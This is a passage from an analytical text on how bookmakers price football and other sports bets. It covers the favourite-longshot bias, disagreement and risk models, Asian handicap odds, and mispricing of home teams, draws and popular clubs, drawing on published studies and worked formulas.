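where m is the margin. With a margin of 5%, the variance is 8.1 for an outcome with a 10% chance and 0.6 for one with a 60% chance.

The bookmaker's margin also shifts betting towards longshots. Suppose a contest has no draws, the favourite has an 80% chance of winning, and bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly from 70% to 90%. At fair odds, half of the bettors would back each side. A 5% margin raises the chance of winning that a bettor must see in the favourite before backing it from 80% to 84.2%, but raises it for the longshot only from 20% to 21.1%. Then 29% of potential bettors back the favourite, 44% back the longshot and the rest do not bet. A competitive bookmaker therefore takes most of its bets on the longshot.

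A bookmaker can remove its risk by setting odds in inverse proportion to the stakes, as a racetrack pool does. If bettors' beliefs are spread evenly from d below to d above the true chance p, these odds are (1 − m)(1 + 2d)/(p + d). With m and d both at 0.05, the expected payout is 0.70 for a 10% chance, 0.90 for a 30% chance and 0.96 for a 60% chance. Whelan calculates that a bookmaker with an ordinary dislike of risk would choose odds close to these. Rivals would not offer better odds on longshots, because they would attract too many risky bets.

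The calculation treats each match as the bookmaker's whole business. Whelan argues that taking bets on many matches would not change the outcome, because their risks are independent. But the bookmaker in the model cares about its rate of profit, and the variance of its average rate over 1,000 independent matches of equal size is a thousandth of the variance for one match. A large bookmaker should therefore care little about the result of an ordinary league match, and most of the effect would disappear.

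Uncertainty about the true chances could have a similar effect even on a bookmaker who does not mind risk. Suppose the favourite's true chance is 60% and there is no margin. A bookmaker who believes it is 70% offers 3.33 on the longshot instead of 2.50, which is 33% too generous. One who believes it is 50% offers 2.00 on the favourite instead of 1.67, which is 20% too generous. The same 10-point error therefore costs more on the longshot. *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (Nash, 2018) uses this asymmetry to explain why longshots are priced worse. If two people bet against each other using estimates that are right on average but noisy, they must agree on shorter odds for unlikely outcomes, or the one offering the odds will lose money over time.

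### Disagreement among bettors

Hegarty and Whelan explain the worse odds on longshots by disagreement among bettors, who are right on average about the chances. The bookmaker knows the true chances and has no competitor, and the explanation doesn't require anyone to dislike risk. In *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, Whelan gives the example of a match between Manchester City, who have an 80% chance of winning, and Burnley, who have 20%. A bettor who believes City have a 90% chance accepts odds one ninth below the fair price, while one who believes Burnley have a 30% chance accepts odds one third below it. (Whelan gives this last figure as 50%, but one third is correct by the measure he uses for City.) Both bettors overestimate by ten percentage points, but this is a much larger error relative to Burnley's small chance.

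Now let bettors' beliefs b spread evenly from p − d to p + d, where p is the true chance. Each bettor stakes 1 if the bet looks at least fair, which means bD ≥ 1, or b ≥ 1/D, where D is the decimal odds. The share of people who bet is the part of the range above 1/D:

S(D) = (p + d − 1/D) / (2d).

The bookmaker has running costs of c per unit staked and pays out pD on average, so it keeps 1 − c − pD from each bet. Its expected profit is

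(1 − c − pD) × (p + d − 1/D) / (2d).

Better odds attract more bettors but leave less profit on each bet. After multiplying out, only two terms depend on D: −(1 − c)/D and −p(p + d)D, both divided by 2d. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − c)/D² = p(p + d), so D = √((1 − c) / (p(p + d))).

Multiplying by p gives the expected payout:

pD = √((1 − c) × p/(p + d)).

The fraction p/(p + d) is close to 1 when p is much larger than d, and falls quickly as p becomes small. If the bookmaker's forecast is correct, with c = 0.025 and d = 0.06, the expected payout is 0.78 at p = 0.10, 0.90 at p = 0.30 and 0.94 at p = 0.60.

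The next table compares this formula with data from four of the ten groups of bets in Hegarty and Whelan's 84,230 matches. The true probabilities are estimated from the observed payouts.

| Normalised probability | Estimated true probability | Observed payout | Payout in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 12.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 26% | 25% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 48% | 48% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 63% | 66% | 0.98 | 0.95 |

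The formula reproduces the steep fall among longshots, but its payouts are too low throughout, most of all for strong favourites. One reason is that it uses the same d for every outcome. Hegarty and Whelan's version for football applies a d of 0.06 only to the favourite's chance, and beliefs about the other results follow from that. If the favourite has a 50% chance, a bettor who rates its chance six percentage points higher rates the underdog's about four points lower and the draw's about two points lower. Hegarty and Whelan chose 0.06 to match the average overround, not the losses at different odds, so the similar shape is evidence for the model. *Market structure and prices in online betting markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2026) extends the comparison to more than 150,000 matches.

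A risk-averse bookmaker would produce a similar curve, so the curve alone cannot show which explanation is right. Draws provide a more specific test. In an even match, bettors disagree about which team is better but largely agree about the chance of a draw, so the model predicts a small margin on draws. When one team is a strong favourite, nearly everyone agrees that the outsider will not win, but bettors disagree about whether it can draw. A bet on the draw is then worse value than a bet on an outsider with the same chance of success. Hegarty and Whelan found both patterns in the football data. A simple taste for risk would not produce them, because it depends on the odds and not on which result the bet is on.

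Competition removes the bias from this model. Each bookmaker must then accept a normal rate of profit r on every bet, which means 1 − c − pD = r. The odds are (1 − c − r)/p, and the expected payout is 1 − c − r for a bet on any outcome. Optimists about Burnley would still accept worse odds, but another bookmaker offers better ones, so disagreement among bettors affects only the number of bets.

Dozens of soft bookmakers quote odds on the same match, so they are not literally a monopoly. Hegarty and Whelan reply that these firms rarely compete on price and may even ban customers who always take the best odds. The trend is harder to reconcile with the model. Between 2011/12 and 2021/22, the loss implied by the overround fell by 1.9 percentage points without any clear decline in the bias. If stronger competition or less disagreement had caused the fall, the bias should have shrunk as well. Lower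 costs would leave the bias almost unchanged, but even removing a cost of 2.5% altogether raises payouts by only 1.3% in the formula. The yearly estimates of the bias vary too much for this evidence to be decisive.

### Exploiting the public's errors

The economist Steven Levitt (2004) argued that bookmakers exploit their customers' predictable errors. In his account, they offer slightly poor odds on the side that the public prefers, and accept more risk for a higher average profit. Betting folklore holds that a bookmaker should balance the stakes on the two sides of a bet so that its profit is safe whatever happens.

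American handicap bets show how a bookmaker can profit from uneven stakes. A winning stake of 1 typically earns a profit of 0.909 on either side, so with equal stakes on both sides the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of the money. If 60% of the money is on a side that wins only 48% of the time, the bookmaker loses 14.5% of the stakes when that side wins and gains 23.6% when it loses, for an average profit of 5.3%. If each side won half the time, the uneven stakes would add risk, but the average profit would still be 4.5%.

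Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit–Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, points out that Levitt treats the division of the stakes as unrelated to the result. Without this assumption, the bookmaker's average profit per unit staked is

(1 + w)Q − w,

where w is the profit on a winning stake of 1 and Q is the average share of the money on the losing side. If the public acts as a single bettor, Q is the probability that it picks the wrong side, so the bookmaker's profit rises in step with the public's prediction error. The equation is a piece of accounting. It holds for any odds in a market of this kind, so it cannot explain why a bookmaker chose them.

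Dmochowski applied the idea to 1,139 baseball games from the summer of 2026. The favourites' share of the money exceeded their implied probability by 25 to 30 percentage points, which gave the bookmaker a strong reason to offer worse odds on them. The bookmaker earned an estimated 5.2% (confidence interval 0.9% to 9.4%), compared with the 4.4% it would have earned from balanced stakes. Dmochowski nevertheless detected no distortion in the odds, though one of up to 3.7 percentage points remained plausible. The error for football outcomes priced at 14% is about 1.6 points, so the baseball test could easily miss a distortion of that size.

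The same data show no significant tendency for money to go on the eventual winner, either among games with a home favourite or among those with an away favourite. There would be such a tendency if insiders were important. The odds also did not respond measurably to hourly changes in the stakes, which is evidence against the idea that this bookmaker was balancing its book.

In Levitt's argument, which side is poor value depends on which side the public prefers. If the public prefers favourites, as in these baseball games, a bookmaker gains by worsening the odds on favourites, which produces the reverse bias. The argument can explain the usual bias in football only if the public leans towards longshots. For a similar reason, a bookmaker could offer poor odds on a popular club whether or not it is the favourite.

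### Whether the bookmaker's forecast is wrong

In the models of Shin, Whelan, and Hegarty and Whelan, and in Levitt's argument, the bookmaker knows the true chances and chooses odds that do not match them. A reader who knows the pricing rule can then work back to the forecast. In the disagreement model, solving for p gives

p = ½ × (√(d² + 4(1 − c)/D²) − d).

For the match with odds of 1.50, 4.20 and 7.00, and costs of 2.5%, the three probabilities sum to 1 if d is about 0.024. This gives probabilities of about 64.7%, 22.4% and 13.0%, compared with normalised probabilities of 63.6%, 22.7% and 13.6%. The calculation uses the simple version of the model, which assumes equal disagreement about all three outcomes. If the bookmaker is risk-averse or exploits the public's errors, the odds also depend on where customers place their money. Two matches with the same chances can then have different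 odds, so a forecast can't be worked out from the odds alone.

When bettors misjudge longshots, the forecast behind the odds can also be wrong, but only if the people who set the price make the same mistake. A bookmaker who knows that customers overrate longshots still has a correct forecast and can profit from their error. If the bookmaker also believes that a 12% chance is 14%, the forecast is wrong. Past results can still be used to correct it if the error depends only on the price and not on the team.

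The exchange prices suggest that the bias in bookmakers' football odds comes mainly from the margin, not the forecast. Soft bookmakers can see these nearly unbiased prices before kick-off and often copy or buy sharp firms' odds, so they probably know that their longshot odds are too short. However, Whelan's exchange test compares outcomes by probability, not by team. If the market overrated some clubs and underrated others at the same price, the errors could cancel and the test would not detect them.

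## Asian handicap odds on the same matches

Bookmakers also offer Asian handicap odds on most football matches. An Asian handicap bet deducts goals from the stronger team's score before settlement, so customers bet on the margin of victory rather than the result. The bet was almost unknown outside Asia in the 1990s, and Hegarty and Whelan think it now accounts for a large share of the money bet on European football. Sharp bookmakers take most of that money, although soft ones also offer the bet.

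### Refunds and split stakes

Handicaps change in steps of a quarter of a goal. Suppose the odds are 1.85 on the stronger team and 2.05 on the weaker. The table shows what a stake of 1 returns under three handicaps, first for a bet on the stronger team and then for a bet on the weaker team.

| Result | Handicap 1.5 | Handicap 1 | Handicap 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger team wins by two or more | 1.85 / 0 | 1.85 / 0 | 1.85 / 0 |
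| Stronger team wins by one | 0 / 2.05 | 1 / 1 | 0.50 / 1.525 |
| Draw, or weaker team wins | 0 / 2.05 | 0 / 2.05 | 0 / 2.05 |

With a handicap of 1.5, one side of the bet always wins. With a handicap of 1, a one-goal win by the stronger team makes the adjusted score level, and the bookmaker refunds both bets. A handicap of 1.25 puts half the stake on a handicap of 1 and half on a handicap of 1.5. If the stronger team wins by one goal, someone who bet 1 on the weaker team gets back 0.50 from the half staked at 1 and gets 1.025 from the half staked at 1.5. Someone who bet 1 on the stronger team gets only the 0.50. A handicap of 0.75 splits the stake between 0.5 and 1, so after a one-goal win, those who backed the stronger team win half of their bet and get the other half refunded.

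### From two odds to probabilities

With a half-goal handicap, the two odds are enough. As in the 1X2 market, the calculation assumes that every bet on the match has the same expected payout. If D_S and D_W are the odds on the stronger and weaker teams, the stronger team's chance of beating the handicap is

P_S = D_W / (D_S + D_W) = 2.05 / 3.90 = 52.6%.

The weaker team's chance is 47.4%, and the expected payout is 0.972.

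A whole-goal handicap has three outcomes but only two odds. Let r be the probability of a refund and M the common expected payout. Then

P_S D_S + r = M, P_W D_W + r = M, and P_S + r + P_W = 1.

These are three equations with four unknowns. Hegarty and Whelan tried giving M the same value in every match, but some of the resulting probabilities were below 0 or above 1. They therefore set r to the share of bets of each type that had ended in a refund, which was 28.3% for whole-goal handicaps. The solution is

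P_S = (1 − r) × D_W / (D_S + D_W).

At the same odds, a bet on the stronger team now has a 37.7% chance of winning and one on the weaker team has a 34.0% chance, and M is 0.980. An error in r would change both chances by the same proportion, so it would not affect the comparison between them.

For a handicap of 1.25, the factor 1 − r becomes 1 − r/2, where r is the probability of the middle result, 29.3% in the data. A bet on the stronger team then has a 44.9% chance of paying out in full, and a bet on the weaker team has a 25.9% chance. Odds of 2.05 on the weaker team can therefore correspond to a chance of full payout from 25.9% to 47.4%, depending on the handicap.

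The method works only if refunds are about equally likely in all matches with the same type of handicap. Hegarty and Whelan tested this on the 63,468 matches in their sample where a full or partial refund was possible. They tried to predict refunds from the league, the season, the type of handicap and the two handicap odds. Together these explained 0.3% of the variation, and neither the odds nor the season had a significant effect. The results were the same when they estimated r only from earlier seasons.

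This evidence is good but incomplete. The handicap absorbs most of the difference between the teams, so the odds stay close to 2 whether or not the teams are evenly matched, and would not reveal much about refunds. The regression also groups handicaps by their fraction, not their size, so it puts 0 and 2 together, although a refund requires a draw at a handicap of 0 and a two-goal win at a handicap of 2. Researchers can avoid the assumption when a bookmaker quotes several handicaps on the same match. For example, the chance of winning by exactly one goal is the chance of beating a handicap of 0.5 minus the chance of beating 1.5.

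### Losses and calibration

Hegarty and Whelan applied the method to the matches in which they had found a strong favourite-longshot bias in 1X2 odds. The 84,230 matches provide 168,460 handicap bets, one on each team. These bets lost 3.6% on average, the same loss the odds implied. Hegarty and Whelan sorted the bets into tenths by the estimated chance of a full payout, which averaged 26% in the lowest tenth and 53% in the highest.

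| Estimated chance | Average loss, 1X2 | Average loss, Asian handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| 48% | 6.1% | 4.1% |

Unlike in the 1X2 market, bettors lost slightly less on the less likely outcomes. A regression that controls for league, season and type of handicap shows a similar pattern. Bets in the most likely tenth of outcomes returned 2.5 percentage points less than those in the least likely tenth, and bets in the second most likely tenth returned 1.8 points less. No other tenth differed significantly from the least likely, so the evidence for a reverse bias is weak.

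The probabilities were also well calibrated. Across 20 groups of bets, the share that won in full matched the estimates, and the slope in a regression was not significantly different from 1. Quarter-goal handicaps were the most demanding test, because the method predicts very different chances for the two teams. For handicaps ending in .25, the estimated chance of a full payout was 42.3% for the stronger team and 28.4% for the weaker team. The actual shares were 42.2% and 28.5%.

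*Asian Handicap football betting with Rating-based Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (Constantinou, 2020), however, concludes that the handicap market shares the inefficiencies of the 1X2 market. Constantinou chose bets over 13 Premier League seasons by combining team ratings with a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities. His finding is compatible with Hegarty and Whelan's because he looked for individual matches with wrong prices, while they averaged thousands of bets with similar probabilities, which can cancel out errors in opposite directions.

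### Why the bias is missing

One possible reason is that professional syndicates prefer sharp bookmakers, while people who bet small sums, and perhaps enjoy longshots, mostly stay with soft ones. Another is competition, the explanation Whelan (2026) favours in *Betting with a Point Spread*. Sharp bookmakers seem to compete on price and worry little about risk, which are his models' two conditions for unbiased odds.

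The main alternative comes from American sports, where bookmakers offer both a bet on the winner and a spread bet. The bookmaker sets the spread, a handicap in points, so that each side has about a 50% chance at the same odds. *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?* (Moskowitz and Vasudevan, 2020) compares the two bets in 36,609 basketball and American football games. In the bet on the winner, backing the biggest underdogs lost 22.6% and backing the biggest favourites lost 0.5%. For spread bets on the same games, sorted in the same order, average losses ranged from 2.8% to 6.3% without any clear pattern.

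Moskowitz and Vasudevan argue that a general tendency to overrate underdogs would have distorted the spreads too. The two markets are also unlikely to have used different information, because the same bookmakers priced both. The spread alone explained 20.85% of the variation in who won, the win odds alone explained 20.66%, and the two together explained 20.87%. People could still overrate underdogs' chances of winning if they judged the expected margin correctly but overestimated how much results vary around it. Moskowitz and Vasudevan consider this improbable because the actual variation hardly differed between close and unequal games. They conclude that bettors mainly like bets with a small chance of a large prize, which spread bets do not offer.

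Whelan replies that the disagreement model also predicts equal returns on even bets, and that bettors' taste for risk alone would not stop rival bookmakers from offering better odds on longshots. He also argues that Asian handicap bets are not all even bets. Their chances of a full payout range from about 25% to 55%, so if riskier bets had worse returns, the handicap data should show it.

The third argument is weaker than it looks, because a handicap bet can have a low chance of paying out in full without being a longshot. In the example with a handicap of 1.25, the bet on the weaker team has a 25.9% chance of winning in full and a 29.3% chance of winning on half the stake, so it makes a profit more than half the time. The variance of its payout is about 0.8, compared with about 2.4 for a typical 1X2 bet at odds of 3.60, which has a similar chance of winning in full. Four fifths of the handicap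 odds in Hegarty and Whelan's data lie between 1.77 and 2.08, and bets at such odds show little favourite-longshot bias in the 1X2 market either. The handicap data therefore contain almost no real longshots and can't be used to test whether a competitive market would price them fairly.

Betfair's exchange prices are nearly unbiased and cover 1X2 longshots, so they are better evidence that market structure is the main cause of the bias in football. However, Moskowitz and Vasudevan have evidence against the explanation that bettors disagree about teams' chances. If only people with unusual beliefs backed underdogs, the most extreme underdogs should attract the fewest bets, but they attracted a larger share than moderate ones.

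The American pattern may not hold in every sport. In *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?*, Krieger and Shank (2026) found that betting $110 on every underdog in the National Football League lost $3.11 per game on the spread but less than one cent on the win bet. Moskowitz and Vasudevan's sample included only 1,843 professional American football games, compared with 21,982 college basketball games.

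Competition has not removed every difference in returns from the handicap market either. *Do Gamblers Understand Complex Bets?* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) reports average losses of 4.16% on half-goal handicaps, about 3.6% on quarter-goal ones and 3.24% on whole-goal ones. The average odds were about 1.92 for all three, although a possible refund makes a bet worth more. The difference was larger on the 24,138 matches for which Pinnacle quoted handicaps of both 1 and 1.5, where bettors lost 2.98% at the first and 4.76% at the second. Hegarty and Whelan think the most likely explanation is that customers ignore refunds when they judge the odds. If so, competition equalises the odds that customers compare, even when the expected losses differ.

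The type of handicap could also explain part of the apparent reverse bias. Bets with a 26% chance of a full payout are mostly on quarter-goal handicaps, while those near 50% are mostly on half-goal handicaps. The difference in average loss between those two types is about the same as the difference between the 3.5% and 4.1% in the table.

### The handicap as a gap in goals

The handicap has an advantage for measuring team strength because a larger handicap turns an unequal match, where the bias distorts 1X2 probabilities most, into a nearly even bet. This holds whatever the reason the bias is missing. The handicap is also in goals, so it can serve as a direct estimate of the gap between the two teams on the day. Hegarty and Whelan (2023) used the market's implied goal differences this way in *The Wisdom of No Crowds* to study matches in empty stadiums.

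The estimate is accurate on average. In 20,762 matches with half-goal handicaps, the odds gave the stronger team a 49.5% chance of beating the handicap, and it did so 48.9% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant and corresponds to about 0.03 of a goal.

For a single match, the handicap alone is a rough measure. It moves in quarter-goal steps, so it rarely equals the goal difference that the market expects. Asian handicap bookmakers also tend to respond to news or heavy betting by changing the odds rather than the handicap, whereas American bookmakers usually move the spread. Two matches with a handicap of 1.5 can therefore have different expected margins, and the odds are needed to tell them apart.

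For example, suppose that each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of fairly rare events, and that the expected total is about three goals. A 50% chance of beating a handicap of 1.5 then implies an expected margin of about 1.6 goals, and the 52.6% chance from odds of 1.85 and 2.05 implies about 1.7. Using the handicap alone would understate that margin by about 0.2 of a goal, nearly a quarter-goal step.

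The football-data.co.uk archive records only one handicap per match. Buchdahl told Hegarty and Whelan that he chooses the one that is closest to an even bet and quoted by the most bookmakers. These are usually the same handicap, and when they differ, he sometimes prefers the more even bet. This keeps the recorded handicap near the expected margin, but it leaves out the other handicaps, whose odds would show how the market's probabilities are spread over different margins of victory.

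Teams with the same expected advantage in goals can also have different chances of winning. In the same Poisson model, a team expected to score 1.5 goals against an opponent expected to score 0.5 loses 12% of the time. If the two teams are expected to score 2.5 and 1.5, the gap is still one goal, but the stronger team loses 22% of the time. Converting a handicap into a chance of winning therefore requires an estimate of the total number of goals.

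## Errors about home teams, draws, popular clubs and recent form

Besides the favourite-longshot bias, odds can contain errors that depend on the venue, the type of outcome or the club. A correction based only on the odds cannot remove these errors.

### Home teams

Odds could misstate home teams' chances for two reasons. Bookmakers may misjudge how much playing at home helps, or they may judge it correctly but offer worse odds on visiting teams because customers like to back them. Forrest and Simmons (2008), in *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, prefer the second explanation because earlier research had found that odds-setters forecast at least as well as the best statistical model of the time.

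Forrest and Simmons's main sample has 1,510 matches from Spain's top division between 2001/02 and 2004/05, with odds from the bookmaker Interwetten. The normalised probability of a home win averaged 45.6%, but home teams won 48.1% of the matches, a gap of just under two standard errors. They then fitted a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It predicts whether a bet on a team wins from the normalised probability, the venue, and the difference between the two clubs' average home attendances in the previous season. At the same normalised probability and attendance difference, a home team was about 17.5 percentage points more likely to win than an away team.

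The estimate is much larger than the raw gap partly because the same model includes a reverse favourite-longshot bias. Each extra percentage point of normalised probability corresponded to an increase of only about 0.65 percentage points in the win rate. Home teams usually have the shorter odds, so the two effects largely cancel out in most matches.

An error in the data may also have contributed. Forrest and Simmons report that away teams won 19.7% of the matches and that 32.3% were draws. For the same division over the next fourteen seasons, Winkelmann and colleagues count 47.5% home wins, almost the same share as in the earlier data, and 28.4% away wins, which leaves 24.1% for draws. If the earlier data recorded some away wins as draws, bets on away teams would look worse than they were, and the estimated home effect would be too large. Forrest and Simmons also estimated a home effect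 of 6.2 points in 907 Scottish matches with William Hill odds, but it was not statistically significant.

Constantinou and Fenton looked at matches in which a home win or an away win was the least likely of the three results. The table shows the average return from betting on that result in their seven seasons of data.

| Top division | Home win least likely | Away win least likely |
|---|---|---|
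| England | +6.5% | −26.2% |
| Germany | +5.1% | −3.7% |
| Italy | −17.6% | −25.3% |
| Spain | −14.1% | −11.1% |

Bets on home underdogs were profitable in two countries and lost heavily in the other two, and in Spain they did worse than bets on away underdogs. These averages are imprecise, since the standard error for England would be about 9 percentage points if there were about 500 such bets at odds of about 5. Constantinou and Fenton infer that bettors prefer to bet on away teams. Researchers studying American football similarly explain good returns on home underdogs by saying that people like to bet on the best teams, which are often favourites even when they travel.

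Later researchers give opposite accounts of another study, by Vlastakis, Dotsis and Markellos (2009). Wheatcroft (2020), in *Profiting from overreaction in soccer betting odds*, reports that the study found more generous odds on home favourites than on away favourites. Winkelmann and colleagues list heavy favourites, especially away from home, as the study's profitable bets. Wheatcroft also reports that Daunhawer, Schoch and Kosub (2017) found no evidence of a difference between home and away favourites in European football.

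The largest sample shows no general error about home teams. In the 84,230 matches that Hegarty and Whelan studied, bets on away teams paid back 0.005 more per unit staked than bets on home teams in the same probability decile (standard error 0.007, 95% confidence interval about −0.009 to +0.020). For a team with a 30% chance of winning, a difference of 0.020 corresponds to about 0.6 percentage points of probability. But this regression does not test home underdogs separately, and errors in opposite directions in different countries could cancel out.

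A uniform error about home teams largely cancels over a full season and has little effect on a ranking even before then. Suppose a home team's true expected result is 0.60 but the odds imply 0.575. The estimated rating gap is then about 18 Elo points too small. After 19 matches, a club that has played 11 at home and 8 away is underrated by about 3 points on average. An error confined to home underdogs would not cancel. Weak clubs are often underdogs at home and the strongest clubs almost never are, so a ranking based on odds that underrate home underdogs would place weak clubs too far below strong ones.

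### Matches without spectators

When football resumed in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic, teams played in empty stadiums, and bookmakers had almost no past matches of this kind to learn from. In *Integrity at Stake*, Winkelmann and colleagues list the reduced home advantage in this period among the specific cases in which researchers have found inefficient odds, citing a 2021 study by Winkelmann and others.

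Before the pandemic, home advantage was worth about 0.25 goals per match. When bookmakers began to take Asian handicap bets on matches without crowds, their handicaps implied that they expected about half of that. Hegarty and Whelan compared this expected fall with the actual one, adding new matches each week. The two differed at first, and some economists took the difference as evidence of inefficiency. Whelan disagrees, arguing that the early averages came from very few matches. As matches accumulated, the actual fall settled close to the one the bookmakers had expected.

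The arithmetic supports him. If goals follow a Poisson distribution with a total of about three per match, the goal difference has a standard deviation of about 1.7. After 100 matches, the average home advantage has a standard error of 0.17 goals, which is larger than the whole fall of 0.125. A fall of that size equals two standard errors only after about 770 matches. This imprecision also limits the claim that the handicaps were exactly right, since the standard error is still about 0.04 goals after 2,000 matches. The evidence comes from the handicap market, so it does not rule out errors in the 1X2 odds of soft bookmakers.

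Even correct odds from this period can produce wrong ratings. If the true home advantage has halved, a method that always subtracts 80 Elo points for it will rate every home team about 40 points too low relative to its visitor. Many leagues had only part of the 2019/20 season left to play, so clubs with more home matches remaining would wrongly lose rating points.

### Draws

Draws attract less money than wins. In Winkelmann and colleagues' records of bets placed during 1,097 matches in Italy's second division, more than 80% of the stakes were on one team or the other to win. Forrest and Simmons left draws out of their study because "the draw has no fans".

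At the same probability, draws are slightly better bets than wins. Hegarty and Whelan found that bets on draws paid back 0.025 more per unit staked than bets on home teams in the same tenth of probabilities, with a standard error of 0.011. At a normalised probability of 26%, this means that draws happen about 0.7 percentage points more often than wins at the same odds. Overall, though, bets on draws in the same data lost slightly more on average, about 8.0% compared with 7.8% for bets on the two teams, because losses are small on strong favourites and draws seldom have a high probability.

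The disagreement model explains why bettors lose less on draws than on outsiders. Suppose the favourite has a 50% chance, and the draw and the outsider have 25% each. If the most optimistic bettors overrate the draw by two percentage points and the outsider by four, the formula for a monopolist's odds gives expected payouts of 0.95 on the draw and 0.92 on the outsider. The model also predicts that bettors will lose about as much on draws as on strong favourites when the chance of a draw is close to one third. Whelan (2026) explains in *Applications of the Monopoly Model* that the draw's advantage disappears when there is a very strong favourite. Hegarty and Whelan (2026) confirm the prediction about draws in a larger sample.

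Deschamps and Gergaud (2007), in *Efficiency in Betting Markets*, also found higher returns on draws than on home or away wins in English football from 2002 to 2006. Home and away odds showed the usual favourite-longshot bias, but draw odds showed the reverse, so the less likely draws were the better bets. These opposite results are probably why later researchers cite the article on both sides of the debate about the bias. The finding on draws conflicts with the disagreement model, in which a draw becomes a worse bet as one team's superiority grows.

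In *Fear of the Draw, Consumption and Mistaken Heuristics*, Lezana (2026) reports abnormal returns in the Premier League from a betting strategy that compares the odds with estimated probabilities, particularly when it backs draws and away teams. Because the strategy selects its bets, its returns do not measure the average error in the odds on draws.

By contrast, Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2019) examined the odds of 51 bookmakers on more than 16,000 English matches since 2010 and found generally no bias for or against any type of result. Their sample may be too small to show whether such a bias exists. If precision depends only on the number of matches, the standard error of 0.011 in Hegarty and Whelan's data would rise to 0.025 in a sample of 16,000, which is as large as the effect.

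The error in draw odds hardly affects a ranking. In the example match, with probabilities of 63.6%, 22.7% and 13.6%, adding 0.7 percentage points to the draw and reducing the other two in proportion lowers the rating gap from 191 points to about 189. In an even match, the gap does not change.

### Why fans may get better or worse odds

In a betting pool, extra money from fans automatically lowers the payout on their team. A bookmaker can choose how to respond, and the most profitable choice depends on what fans do when the odds get worse.

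Kuypers (2000) assumed that everyone has already decided to bet on the match. In his example, six of ten bettors support Manchester United and overrate its chances, while the other four judge its chances correctly. The bookmaker gains by shortening the odds on United, because the fans still accept the shorter odds. Levitt's argument that bookmakers exploit their customers' preferences leads to the same prediction. The bookmaker can shorten the odds on one team only so far before the odds on the other become long enough for professionals to exploit.

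Forrest and Simmons object that a United fan who dislikes the odds will bet less, bet elsewhere or not bet at all. The fan will not back Liverpool instead, just as the fan would not buy a Liverpool shirt because United's went up in price. A bookmaker may therefore earn more by offering fans better odds and taking more of their bets.

A formula that Hegarty and Whelan take from Montone (2021) shows how both results can occur. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which stakes on a team rise when its odds rise by 1%, and let c be the bookmaker's cost per unit staked. The most profitable expected payout is

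pD = (1 − c) × ε / (1 + ε).

With costs of 2.5%, an elasticity of 10 gives a payout of 0.89, and the odds for a team with a 50% chance of winning are 1.77. An elasticity of 30 gives a payout of 0.94 and odds of 1.89 for the same team. Fans who bet out of loyalty at any price make demand less elastic and worsen the odds on their club. Fans who compare prices before they bet have the opposite effect.

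American studies suggest that fans get worse odds when they bet on their own team. Avery and Chevalier (1999) found worse odds on glamorous American football teams in Las Vegas, and Strumpf (2003) found worse odds on local teams in the records of illegal New York bookmakers. Forrest and Simmons attribute this to a lack of competition. Almost all the Las Vegas bookmakers used the same agency to set odds, and customers of an illegal bookmaker could not easily switch to another. In Europe, by contrast, websites let fans compare many bookmakers.

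Competition for fans can explain better odds on popular clubs only if bookmakers compete harder for those fans than for other customers, because full competition would give every bet the same expected payout. Price competition may also be weak in general. Hegarty and Whelan's account of the favourite-longshot bias assumes that Europe's soft bookmakers rarely compete on price, and Interwetten's average overround of 1.138 in the Spanish sample does not suggest fierce competition.

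### Evidence on popular clubs

In Forrest and Simmons's Spanish data, the odds underrated the better-supported club. With venue and normalised probability held equal, its chance of winning rose by 0.21 percentage points for every 1,000 spectators in the attendance gap. The estimate for Scotland was 0.49 points. Both estimates were statistically significant, and the Spanish result held in all 50 trials in which Forrest and Simmons kept only one randomly chosen bet from each match.

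These figures overstate the mispricing of a typical big club, because big clubs usually have short odds and the Spanish model also contains a reverse favourite-longshot bias. For example, one away team might have a normalised probability of 60% and an attendance advantage of 50,000, while another has a probability of 36%, roughly the average for all bets, and the same support as its opponent. The first team's chance of winning is 24 points higher according to the odds and about 26 points higher according to the model, with 15.6 points from the probability and 10.5 from attendance. The odds therefore understate the difference by about two points, rather than the 10.5 points that the attendance effect alone would suggest.

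Forrest and Simmons also tested a simple betting rule on the 2005/06 season, which they had not used to fit the model. The rule was to back any team with an attendance advantage above a threshold.

| Attendance advantage | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 112 | −8.9% |
| More than 20,000 | 70 | −2.3% |
| More than 30,000 | 37 | −5.7% |

They compare these losses with about 16% for random bets, but the overround they report implies about 12%. With 112 bets at odds near 1.7, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so this season adds little evidence. Odds-setters might also give too little weight to a club's size. A rich club in bad form may be more likely to recover than a poor club with the same recent results. Forrest and Simmons think this explanation is less likely because odds forecast results so well.

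In their review, Winkelmann and colleagues list bets on popular teams as profitable in this study, although all of these strategies lost money. They also report that Franck and others (2011) found a profitable strategy of backing popular teams in English football between 2001 and 2008. They list no profitable strategy for two other studies of popularity, Flepp and others (2016) and Feddersen and others (2017). The study by Feddersen and others covered all five major leagues. The 2026 review in *Integrity at Stake* describes the evidence on popular teams as mixed.

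If odds understate a club's chance of winning by two percentage points in every match, they underrate the club by about 11 Elo points, which could reverse the order of two closely matched clubs. The direction of the error is uncertain. Forrest and Simmons's results imply that odds underrate Spain's biggest clubs, but the odds of a bookmaker who exploits loyal fans would overrate them.

### National teams

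National teams provide a better test, because bookmakers in different countries quote odds on the same match. The true chances are the same for every bookmaker, so researchers can compare their odds without having to measure the teams' strength. Braun and Kvasnicka, in *National Sentiment and Economic Behavior*, collected odds from one online bookmaker in each of 12 countries on 218 qualifying matches for the 2008 European Championship. They tested whether each bookmaker priced its own country's team differently from bookmakers whose countries were not playing, after allowing for each firm's usual pricing.

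They distinguish two forms of national sentiment. Bettors with a perception bias overrate their own team, so bookmakers profit from offering them worse odds. Bettors with a loyalty bias refuse to bet against their team, and bookmakers can profit from offering them better odds.

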